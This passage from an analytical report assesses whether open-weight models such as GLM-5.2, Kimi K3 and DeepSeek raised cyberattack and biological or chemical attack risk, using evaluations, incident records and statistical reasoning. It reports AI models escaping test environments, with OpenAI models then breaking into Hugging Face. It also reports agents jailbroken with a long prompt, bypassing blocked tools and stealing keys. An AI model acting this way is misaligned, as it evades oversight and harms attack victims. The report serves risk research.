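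If the uncensored model was an altered open-weight one, this successful attack depended on open weights. But Cisco Talos doesn't name the model or date the attack. The attack may have happened before June with a model much weaker than Opus 4.5, in which case the attacker didn't need near-frontier ability. This case therefore can't serve as the match for the OALABS case.

Criminals also use open-weight models for less demanding work. EvilTokens, a phishing service that Check Point describes in the same digest, runs two Llama models through the hosting company Groq. The models read up to 5,000 of a victim's emails and draft fraudulent payment requests in the victim's style, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini handles only translation. Check Point thinks the service's makers kept the riskiest writing away from OpenAI because OpenAI monitors its service more closely. The Llama models date from 2024, so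 EvilTokens is weak evidence of what GLM-5.2 made possible.

### What the missing match can show

No published report appears to describe a campaign on the scale of the OALABS case that ran mainly on an open-weight model at Opus 4.5's level. One explanation is that too little time has passed. The OALABS report came out almost seven months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. If attackers adopted GLM-5.2 at the same pace and investigators took as long to find them, an equivalent report would appear in January 2027.

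A rough calculation shows how weak the evidence is. In the seven months after Opus 4.5's release, researchers reported three multi-victim operations that used Claude and that they had learned about from the attackers' own files: the Mexican breach, Bissa Scanner and the OALABS case. If open-model campaigns were reported at the same rate from the day GLM-5.2 was released, there would be about 1.7 reports in four months (3/7 × 4), and the chance of seeing none would be e^−1.7, or 18%. But reports take time to publish, and Unit 42's appeared 12 weeks after the session it describes. With a three-month delay, only campaigns from the first month could have been published by October, and the chance of seeing none rises to e^−0.43, or 65%.

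If attackers would never use open models this way, the probability of seeing no reported cases would be 100%, compared with 65% under equal use. The lack of reports therefore favours no use over equal use by a factor of only 1/0.65, or about 1.5. Even that figure depends on treating three cases as a steady rate and leaving out the Cisco Talos attacker.

Another explanation is that attackers see no reason to switch. As long as a closed model does what they ask, running a private copy of GLM-5.2 adds expense and set-up without improving their abilities. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models, although that sample favoured cloud applications. If this explanation is right, open-model campaigns would become more common when closed providers tighten their safeguards, whether or not a new open model comes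 out. A researcher who looked only at open release dates would miss this cause.

Unequal detection could also explain part of the gap in the record. It can't explain all of it, because attackers' mistakes exposed the three operations in the calculation, and someone who runs GLM-5.2 on a rented server can also leave a directory open. But people who take the trouble to run a private model may be more careful than the OALABS attacker, who asked Claude to edit his CV in the same installation he used for hacking. Check Point Research says all the operations in its spring digest were discovered through attackers' errors or provider monitoring, and none through the victims' own defences.

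### Whether restricting closed models is futile

Uren, a security writer and former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues from the OALABS case that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. He says the attacker could "easily" have got the same automation from Qwen 3.6 on his own hardware. In his view, stricter safeguards on closed models would therefore achieve little and would hinder legitimate security testers, because a provider can't tell their requests from a criminal's without knowing the user's intent. Uren wants governments to spend less effort on safeguards and export bans and more on securing their own and companies' systems, because he expects everyone will eventually be able to run a model as capable as Mythos at home.

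The claim about Qwen is crucial, but Uren doesn't test it. The OALABS Research team says similarly, but more cautiously, that less restrictive models such as Kimi could probably have done the same work. VoidLink offers some support for this. Check Point's researchers gave its recovered plans to the ordinary version of the same coding tool and got code much like the original. They concluded that detailed plans leave the model less room to affect the result. A somewhat weaker model might therefore be enough if the plan is good enough.

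But the OALABS attacker had no good plan, which is why Claude's contribution was so large. Uren himself writes that open models speed up the work of expert users but can't yet run fully automated campaigns on request. A beginner who types two words and relies on the model to do the rest should be hindered most by a weaker model. Complaints about local models on criminal forums earlier in 2026 also suggest this, though they concern models older than Qwen 3.6. Researchers could test this by giving Qwen 3.6 and Opus 4.5 the same vague instructions on a simulated network and comparing how far each gets.

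Those who hold the opposing view argue that Anthropic could not have banned GTG-1002's accounts, warned its victims or published an account of its method if the group had used a private model and made no mistakes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted every operation it describes from December 2025 to August 2026 and shared intelligence with authorities and industry where appropriate.

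Suppose the campaigns that a provider detects would cause a share q of all harm if they weren't stopped, and a share f of their harm is already done when the provider acts. If banned attackers cannot continue elsewhere, monitoring prevents q × (1 − f) of the total harm. A provider that detects campaigns responsible for 30% of the harm, and stops them halfway through that harm, would prevent 15% of the total.

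Anthropic's own cases suggest that f is often high. In one breach, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. They used one stolen access key against several organisations for about three weeks. The published accounts of the OALABS attacker mention no action by either provider, so monitoring may have prevented nothing in that case. The formula leaves out warnings to victims, which can still limit the damage after a theft, for example by prompting them to change passwords.

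Restriction seems to have worked better for the strongest models. Anthropic says that it found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and that attackers used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models instead. Anthropic is reporting on its own products, and it can't report misuse it failed to notice. If the report is broadly right, closed access was still keeping most attackers from the newest capabilities in August 2026. Uren's example involves models that were no longer at the frontier, so it doesn't show that restricting Mythos was pointless.

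Banning an attacker from a closed model also achieves less once the lag ends. Until an open-weight model matches the closed one, a banned attacker has to find another account or use a worse model. After that, the attacker can switch to a private copy of the open model, and the provider can no longer see the operation. Monitoring closed models can therefore give defenders some time, but it protects them less against a given capability as open models reach it.

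## GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, 2026

Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model of its day, but in Meta's tests it never broke into the target machine. By 2026 closed models were better at hacking, so an open-weight model that caught up with one was more dangerous. A low-skilled attacker had used Claude Opus 4.5 to breach at least 14 companies. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this closed model, announced on 7 April, was a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. If open releases increase hacking, the increase should be easier to see after the 2026 releases than after any earlier ones.

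DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out within about four months of each other. None matched Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated network, so these releases test what happens when models of roughly that ability are released with open weights.

### Dates, sizes and running costs

| Model | Weights available | Price |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | About April 2026 | $0.28 per solved task, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |
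| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | $6.12 per solved task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output tokens |

The costs per task come from AISI, which compared each open model with a closed one on cyber tasks that both solved every time. An attacker could pay for about 45 such tasks with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

Kimi K3 is much more expensive to run. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model so far. It uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, which saves computation but not memory, because all 2.8 trillion must be loaded. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, so even three servers with eight H100 chips each would have little memory left over. Moonshot recommends at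 least 64 chips for serving customers, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute.

Most users would pay for a hosted copy instead. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists a discounted price of $0.30 per million tokens for input that the service has recently processed. Even if every token in a 100-million-token attack on AISI's network qualified for the discount, the attack would cost $30, about 25 times as much as with V4-Pro.

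### The joint British and American evaluation

On 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights, UK AISI and CAISI, the two governments' testing institutes, released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on ExploitBench and on the simulated company network with 32 steps. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets, from triggering a flaw to taking full control.

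| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best |

The 76% figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the best closed models.

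The most worrying result is that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which the average of 17 steps doesn't show. An attacker who can choose among many networks doesn't need a reliable model. If the true success rate were 10%, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But one success in ten attempts is weak evidence about the true rate, since it is compatible with anything from under 1% to about 45%.

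The simulation is also easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The public versions have these safeguards on, and an ordinary criminal has to get past them, so the American models' practical advantage for that person is smaller than the table suggests.

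A security company drew a bolder conclusion in August. The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* describes how Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment built by AISI, although it did not try to break into anyone else's systems. The head of Frontier Security, which reported the escape, said that the lack of safeguards made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". But missing safeguards make a model more willing to help with hacking without making it more skilled, and Kimi K3 had failed to take full control with any of the 41 browser flaws.

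### What people expected in July 2026

That month, Axios wrote that China had "just erased America's AI lead". The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that this claim rested on a single public ranking. He estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier, and probably six, and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. The news site Semafor said such models could not yet do much damage.

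AISI warned that defenders had a "short window" before the abilities of frontier closed models might become available without the same safeguards. But it said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the next month, after a two-week delay for safety testing. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. AISI was therefore right to warn that the window was short, at least for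 building exploits, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the newest closed models.

Thezvi also predicted, correctly so far, that Kimi K3's price would prevent it from replacing smaller and cheaper open models. The attackers that investigators have identified since then mostly used cheap DeepSeek models.

Semafor's view is harder to check because "much damage" has no threshold. To be testable, it would need a number of victims or an amount of money lost in attacks run mainly on open models by a given date. The alarming predictions needed the same precision, since a model can catch up on benchmarks without causing more break-ins.

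Moonshot's next release may be less dangerous than its general ability suggests. The company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%, doubling its failure rate. The model still did better than Kimi K3. Nobody has independently verified these figures, and other developers might be able to train some of the missing skill back in.

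### Attacks reported since August

In early October, no published case involving an open model closely matched the OALABS attacks. A much stronger candidate appeared on 8 November, when the research group Malbear Labs described Operation Snowball, an attack on a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, the attacker's agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, one of DeepSeek's cheaper models, for more than two weeks.

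Malbear found more than 70 session transcripts in an unprotected directory. The operator chose a range of targets, put three machines off limits and otherwise sent short messages such as "Go on". The agent entered the provider's network through a flaw in Cisco software that Cisco fixed in August. When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement. The transcripts are good evidence that an open-weight model can carry out most of a real intrusion.

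The scale of the damage is less certain. The claim that the attack reached millions of patient records comes from the agent's own reports, and Malbear's post does not say whether anyone checked it with the victims or whether all 13 organisations were breached. It is also unclear whether the attack needed open weights. The operator used a jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters to prevent refusals, which suggests that the model had not been retrained to stop refusing. The same prompt might have worked on DeepSeek's own service.

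Five days later the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model plan and carry out computer break-ins. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes attacks since at least August on targets in many countries, including South Korean financial institutions that lost the personal data of about 67,000 people. ARTEX can connect to Claude and GPT models as well as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the copies that attackers controlled, because they were capable, fairly cheap and showed no visible resistance when the user described the work as security testing.

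Even an official alert can overstate harm. According to the original version, attackers who targeted users of a backup service gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. A later copy, in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to those systems. The change looks like a correction, so a count of 2,250 break-ins would probably be far too high.

Most ARTEX attacks probably did not depend on downloadable weights, because the program sends its requests to outside model providers. Amazon also recorded ARTEX agents stealing access keys and using them to pay for the models that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. An attacker who steals enough keys therefore doesn't need to have a private copy of a model or find a cheap one.

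The release of ARTEX also complicates any before-and-after comparison. The FBI dates it to July 2026, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) dates it to August. Either way, it appeared within weeks of Kimi K3's weights. If hacking rose that autumn, an interrupted time series could not show whether the cause was a new model or a new program that made existing models easier to use for break-ins. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but other people's copies remain in circulation, much like copies of an open model.

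In August the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. TeamT5 had scripts and logs showing that some of these groups used DeepSeek, so that use is well supported. The doubling is weaker evidence of open models' effect on attacks, because there is no comparison group and the hackers may have expanded their attacks for other reasons. One group also used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's systems, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

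CrowdStrike claimed that a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. In December Microsoft linked another tool, CyberStrikeAI, to an attack on an internet provider in which the intruder planted remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Both accounts suggest that AI is making attacks faster, but the tools' names don't identify which AI models they used.

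The evidence for "Black October" is weaker still. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as a wave of disclosures of critical flaws that marked the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But a disclosed flaw is not an attack, and more disclosures may partly reflect defenders finding more flaws. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but cautions that the industry had many such thefts before.

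For the three models and DeepSeek's cheaper line, the published cases come to this:

| Model | Attacks in which investigators identified it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The campaign in three Asian countries, together with Claude Code | Logs of DeepSeek use, not always with a version |
| DeepSeek Flash | Operation Snowball and many ARTEX attacks | – |
| GLM-5.2 | None | ARTEX can use GLM models |
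| Kimi K3 | None | ARTEX can use Kimi models |

As of its August report, TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3 and thought the model was too expensive for hackers. Attackers seem to care more about price and weak safeguards than about using the most capable open model. If so, Kimi K3's release would be a poor treatment date for studying misuse.

One incident in November did depend on open weights, although nobody appears to have used the model to break in. Someone substituted an uncensored variant for a DeepSeek model that the hosting company Prime Intellect offered to customers, and the switch lasted 53 hours. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the variant's capability scores matched the original's, which helped to hide the change.

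### How GLM-5.2 helped investigate a break-in

In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and examined more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours instead of the usual days, according to *GPT内测失控，入侵Hugging Face！GLM-5.2追查万条记录救场* (Yang, 2026). The headline of *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) credits GLM-5.2 with containing the attack, but Yang describes an investigation.

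Counts of attacks made with open models are therefore gross figures. The net effect of a release is the harm it adds minus the harm it prevents, and prevented harm is harder to observe. If GLM-5.2 helps a company find an intruder a week earlier, no database will list the data theft that this prevented. A release could add 30 break-ins and cut short 40 others, and a list of attacks would show only the 30.

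Most of the misuse did not depend on open weights, and the benefit may not have either. Hugging Face needed a model that would read malicious code, and a closed provider could have offered one to verified defenders. Running GLM-5.2 privately also let the company keep logs from a break-in on its own servers.

### What four to six months can reveal

An attack counts in the public record only after somebody discovers it, investigates it and publishes an account. The 2026 cases give a rough idea of how long this takes:

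| Case | Time from activity to publication |
|---|---|
| Prime Intellect's replaced model | 9 days after the switch ended |
| Autonomous DeepSeek session found by Unit 42 | 12 weeks |
| First known ARTEX attacks, to the FBI alert | About 11 to 15 weeks |
| Operations in Anthropic's September report | Up to 8 months |

The last figure follows from The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026), which describes a report covering the previous eight months. The ARTEX figure is somewhat longer than the actual time to first publication, because other accounts of its misuse had appeared by 8 October. Three months is a reasonable working figure for hacking campaigns, though the true average may well be longer, since the cases that take longest to surface are not yet on the list.

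Let T be the number of months since a release and d the delay to publication, and suppose that every campaign eventually becomes public. If campaigns begin at a steady rate from the first day, the share already published is (T − d)/T. If the monthly number instead grows steadily from zero, as it might while attackers learn to use a model, the share is that fraction squared. With a delay of three months, the shares are:

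| Months since release | Steady rate from the first day | Rate growing from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 6% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% |
| 12 | 75% | 56% |

By late November, Kimi K3's weights had been available for four months. If attackers had begun eight campaigns with it by then, at a growing rate, the expected number of published cases would be only 0.5, and the chance of seeing none would be 61% (e^−0.5). GLM-5.2 had been out for about six months by December, so eight campaigns with it would give two expected published cases and a 14% chance of seeing none.

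Many campaigns never become public, so the absence of a known case is even less informative. If only half of the eight became public, the chance of seeing none would rise to 78% for Kimi K3 and 37% for GLM-5.2. Even a published attack that used GLM-5.2 might appear in the record only as "GLM".

TeamT5 reported in August that it had found no attacks using Kimi K3. This shows even less, because the weights had been available for at most five weeks. With a three-month delay, the first attacks using a private copy would not have become public before late October. TeamT5 may see some attacks sooner because it collects hackers' logs itself, but five weeks is still little time for a group to set up a model of that size, use it and be caught.

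## Mass-casualty attacks and short observation periods

Attackers may already have used GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 in hacking campaigns that nobody has reported yet. A biological or chemical attack that killed hundreds of people would usually be in the news within days, so reporting delays matter less for these attacks. The main difficulty is that they are very rare, and the models discussed here have been available for a few years at most.

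### The historical record

Non-state groups have seldom hurt many people with biological or chemical weapons. Outside war zones, four attacks stand out:

| Year | Place | Attacker | Weapon | Deaths | Others injured or made ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Oregon | Rajneeshee religious movement | Bacteria in restaurant food | 0 | 751 |
| 1994 | Matsumoto, Japan | Aum Shinrikyo, a cult | Nerve agent | 8 | Hundreds |
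| 1995 | Tokyo | Aum Shinrikyo | Nerve agent | 14 | Thousands |
| 2001 | United States | A government scientist, according to the FBI | Anthrax in letters | 5 | 17 |

Each of the Japanese death tolls includes one person who died years later. The Oregon case also shows that a deliberate outbreak can be mistaken for an accident. Health officials first blamed restaurant workers' hygiene, and the movement's role became known about a year later.

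Failed attempts are far more common. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving the poison ricin since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators generally produced crude, impure material. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, is not known to have killed anyone with the biological agents it tried.

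The base rate depends on which attacks count. Four attacks in the 50 years from 1976 to 2025 give a rate of 0.08 a year, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.20. Only the Tokyo attack killed more than ten people, so counting only attacks above that threshold lowers the rate to 0.02 a year. The interval is then 0.0005 to 0.11, and its upper end is more than 200 times its lower end. Including attacks in wars would raise the rate. For example, insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2006 and 2007, although the explosions probably caused most of the deaths.

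A researcher would have to detect any effect of open-weight models against this baseline. For frequent crimes, researchers can improve an imprecise estimate by collecting more incidents, but there are almost no mass-casualty attacks to collect.

### What quiet years can exclude

Suppose that attacks happen independently at an average rate of r a year. The number in t years then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is

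P(no attack) = exp(−rt)

If no attack happens, a researcher can exclude, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. Setting exp(−rt) equal to 0.05 gives rt = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The upper limit on the rate is therefore

r < 3/t

| Time without an attack | Rates this excludes |
|---|---|
| 4 months (Kimi K3's weights, by late November 2026) | Above 9 a year |
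| 2 years (roughly the time since R1's release) | Above 1.5 a year |
| 15 years | Above 0.2 a year |
| 50 years | Above 0.06 a year |
| 200 years | Above 0.015 a year |

Two years without an attack rule out only rates above 1.5 attacks a year, almost 20 times the historical rate of 0.08. If open models had multiplied the historical rate by ten, to 0.8 a year, there would still be a 20% chance of no attacks in two years.

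A smaller change would take much longer to exclude. Suppose the rate was 0.1 attacks a year before a release and a researcher wants to know whether it has doubled to 0.2. Excluding the higher rate takes 15 years without an attack. But even if the release had no effect and the rate stayed at 0.1, the chance of 15 years without an attack is only 22% (exp(−1.5)). So the researcher would probably see at least one attack and be unable to exclude a doubling this way.

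Detecting a real doubling would take even longer. A researcher who knew the old rate exactly would still need about 90 years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level.

The Poisson calculation is also too optimistic in two ways. First, attacks are not independent. Aum Shinrikyo carried out two of the four in the table, so the record contains only three attackers. When attacks cluster, long gaps are more common, so each gap is weaker evidence of a low rate.

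Second, an attacker needs time to prepare. If preparation takes 18 months, an attack that depended on a newly released model could happen only in the last six months of a two-year period. The absence of attacks then rules out only rates above 6 such attacks a year (3/0.5).

### How far two quiet years should change a belief

The upper limits show which rates are implausible, but not how much someone who already has an opinion about the danger should revise it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* provides figures for an example. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The survey asked about the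 risk in 2028, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

The 1.5% estimate depends on what models can do, not on whether anyone can download them. The two figures can still illustrate two views about an open release, one that it left the annual risk at 0.3% and the other that it raised the risk to 1.5%.

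| | Annual risk of 0.3% | Annual risk of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of two quiet years | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| Chance of ten quiet years | 97.0% | 86.0% |
| Expected deaths a year, at 100,000 per epidemic | 300 | 1,500 |

Two quiet years are slightly more likely on the lower-risk view, with a likelihood ratio of 0.994/0.970, or about 1.02. Someone who initially thought the two views equally probable should now give the higher-risk view a probability of 49.4%. Ten quiet years would reduce it to 47%. It would take about 190 quiet years to favour the lower-risk view by ten to one.

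A single epidemic would have a much larger effect. It is five times as likely on the second view, so it would raise the probability of that view from 50% to 83%. Anyone who relies on this kind of evidence will therefore learn almost nothing until a disaster happens. Even an epidemic would not be conclusive, because investigators would still have to find out whether a model had played any part.

Expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause, can be large even though the evidence hardly changes. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, raising the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% would cause an average of 1,200 more deaths a year. Most decades would still pass without any deaths, but 100,000 people or more would die in a few of them. If each epidemic killed a million people, the average would be ten times as large, but years without an epidemic would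 be just as likely.

These averages depend on forecasts, and forecasters disagree widely. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak, that range means 5 to 1,000 expected deaths a year. Two years without such an outbreak favour the 0.005% estimate over the 1% estimate by a factor of only 1.02, so they do almost nothing to settle the disagreement. The question also covered accidents such as laboratory leaks, so not all of the risk comes from terrorism.

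### Attempts and successes

Researchers can learn faster from events that happen more often than a successful attack. The rate of attacks is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the share that succeed:

r = n × p

The ricin cases illustrate both factors: the rate of attempts and p, the chance that an attempt causes mass casualties. There have been more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, or nearly one a year. None caused mass casualties. The rule used for years without an attack also applies to failed attempts, so p for ricin is probably below 3/40, or 7.5%.

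Language models could raise either the number of attempts or the share that succeed. Suppose that there is normally one attempt a year and that 2% succeed. If a model encouraged more people to try, and attempts rose to three a year, three years of complete records would give about an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the model instead made attempts more competent, and 6% succeeded, the rate of successful attacks would also triple, but the number of attempts would not change. The chance of two years without a successful attack would still be 89%.

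A count of plots is therefore useful only for measuring the first kind of change. Measuring the second kind requires an experiment. The count also depends on how many plots the police discover, which could fall if plotters moved to private models.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

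The main outcome was success in all three core tasks. Four people in the language-model group achieved this (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

However, so few people succeeded that the trial could not estimate the models' effect precisely. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made novices much less successful or more than doubled their chances. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and calculated afterwards that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had.

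The partial results were more favourable to the models. People who had the models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it suggests that the models gave some help.

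The participants' experience suggests why the help was modest. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. In one task, the models often gave wrong answers that a novice was unlikely to recognise as wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models became less convinced of their value, while those without it became more convinced that the models would have helped.

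The trial changed forecasters' minds more than years without an attack should. Before the results came out, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues had expected a success rate of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with language models. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, with medians of 30% and 40%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%, although 30 gave the same answer as before and nine gave a higher one. They had also seen one another's forecasts, which may explain some of the change.

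That fall of a third is far larger than two quiet years could justify. In the earlier example, a person who thought risks of 0.3% and 1.5% equally likely had an average estimate of 0.9%, which two quiet years would lower only to 0.89%. A trial can also provide evidence of a higher risk before anyone has attempted an attack. The forecasters said their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without.

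The trial used only closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests turned off. In that respect, participants had roughly what someone would have with a private copy of an equally capable open-weight model. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about as much in biology as in cyber, they reached this level during 2026, and the trial would suggest that they give novices modest help at most. But nobody has measured the lag in biology well enough to be sure.

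Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Success would have been even harder if the participants had needed to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But a real attacker could spend more than eight weeks, have some training, or use a newer model. The trial also did not test experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions.

A further trial could isolate the effect of openness by comparing three groups: one with only the internet, one with a closed model and its normal safeguards, and one with an uncensored open-weight model. The difference between the second and third groups would measure how much open weights help someone willing to misuse them. If those two groups did equally well, the safeguards would not be preventing much. If neither did better than the internet group, neither kind of model would be adding much to a novice's chances.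 Each group would need several hundred people, because forecasters expect success rates with language models to rise only slowly, from 7% in a 2026 repeat to 11% in 2030.

### The terrorism tracker

Attacks with ordinary weapons are much more common than biological or chemical ones. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit organisation in London, keeps a tracker of attacks in which AI played a part. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the tracker contained more than 30 public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence in which AI had been used as an operational assistant. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

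These cases are good evidence that violent people use AI to prepare attacks, but they don't show that the 70 people killed would have lived if the attackers hadn't used it. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes a 16-year-old in Finland who wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025. He didn't need AI to carry out the stabbing. Security agencies rarely publish details of how an attacker used AI, so outsiders often can't judge how much difference it made.

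The number of cases could grow without any increase in violence. Suppose there are 100 attacks and plots every year, and the share of perpetrators who consult a chatbot rises from 20% to 60% as chatbots become more common. A complete tracker would go from 20 cases to 60. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects many more attacks involving AI, but not necessarily more attacks overall. As with cybercrime, only a count of all attacks could show an effect on violence.

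Tech Against Terrorism's announcement does not list the 11 tools, so we can't tell from it how many of the cases involved open-weight models. In the individual attacks where DW names the tool, it is ChatGPT, a closed service. But ChatGPT may be overrepresented, because investigators can obtain a user's conversations from OpenAI or find them in the account. Even if investigators had identified the tool in 30 cases and none had been an open-weight model, the true share of open models in such cases could still be as high as 10% (3/30).

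A study of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram does list AI tools. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge, based it on 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said that both main factions had used AI for weapons support, tactical planning and security. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* adds that foreign trainers had used a projector to show the tools to leading members. Juelich told the news agency AFP that jihadists had long turned to the internet and experienced commanders for advice, but that step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new.

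The tools were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The list shows that an armed group could get what it wanted from mainstream products, most of them closed. DeepSeek and Meta have published weights but also run chatbots, so the list doesn't show that any of the militants ran a model themselves. Interviews have an advantage over company records for comparing open and closed models, because a former member can describe a model run privately as easily as a hosted one.

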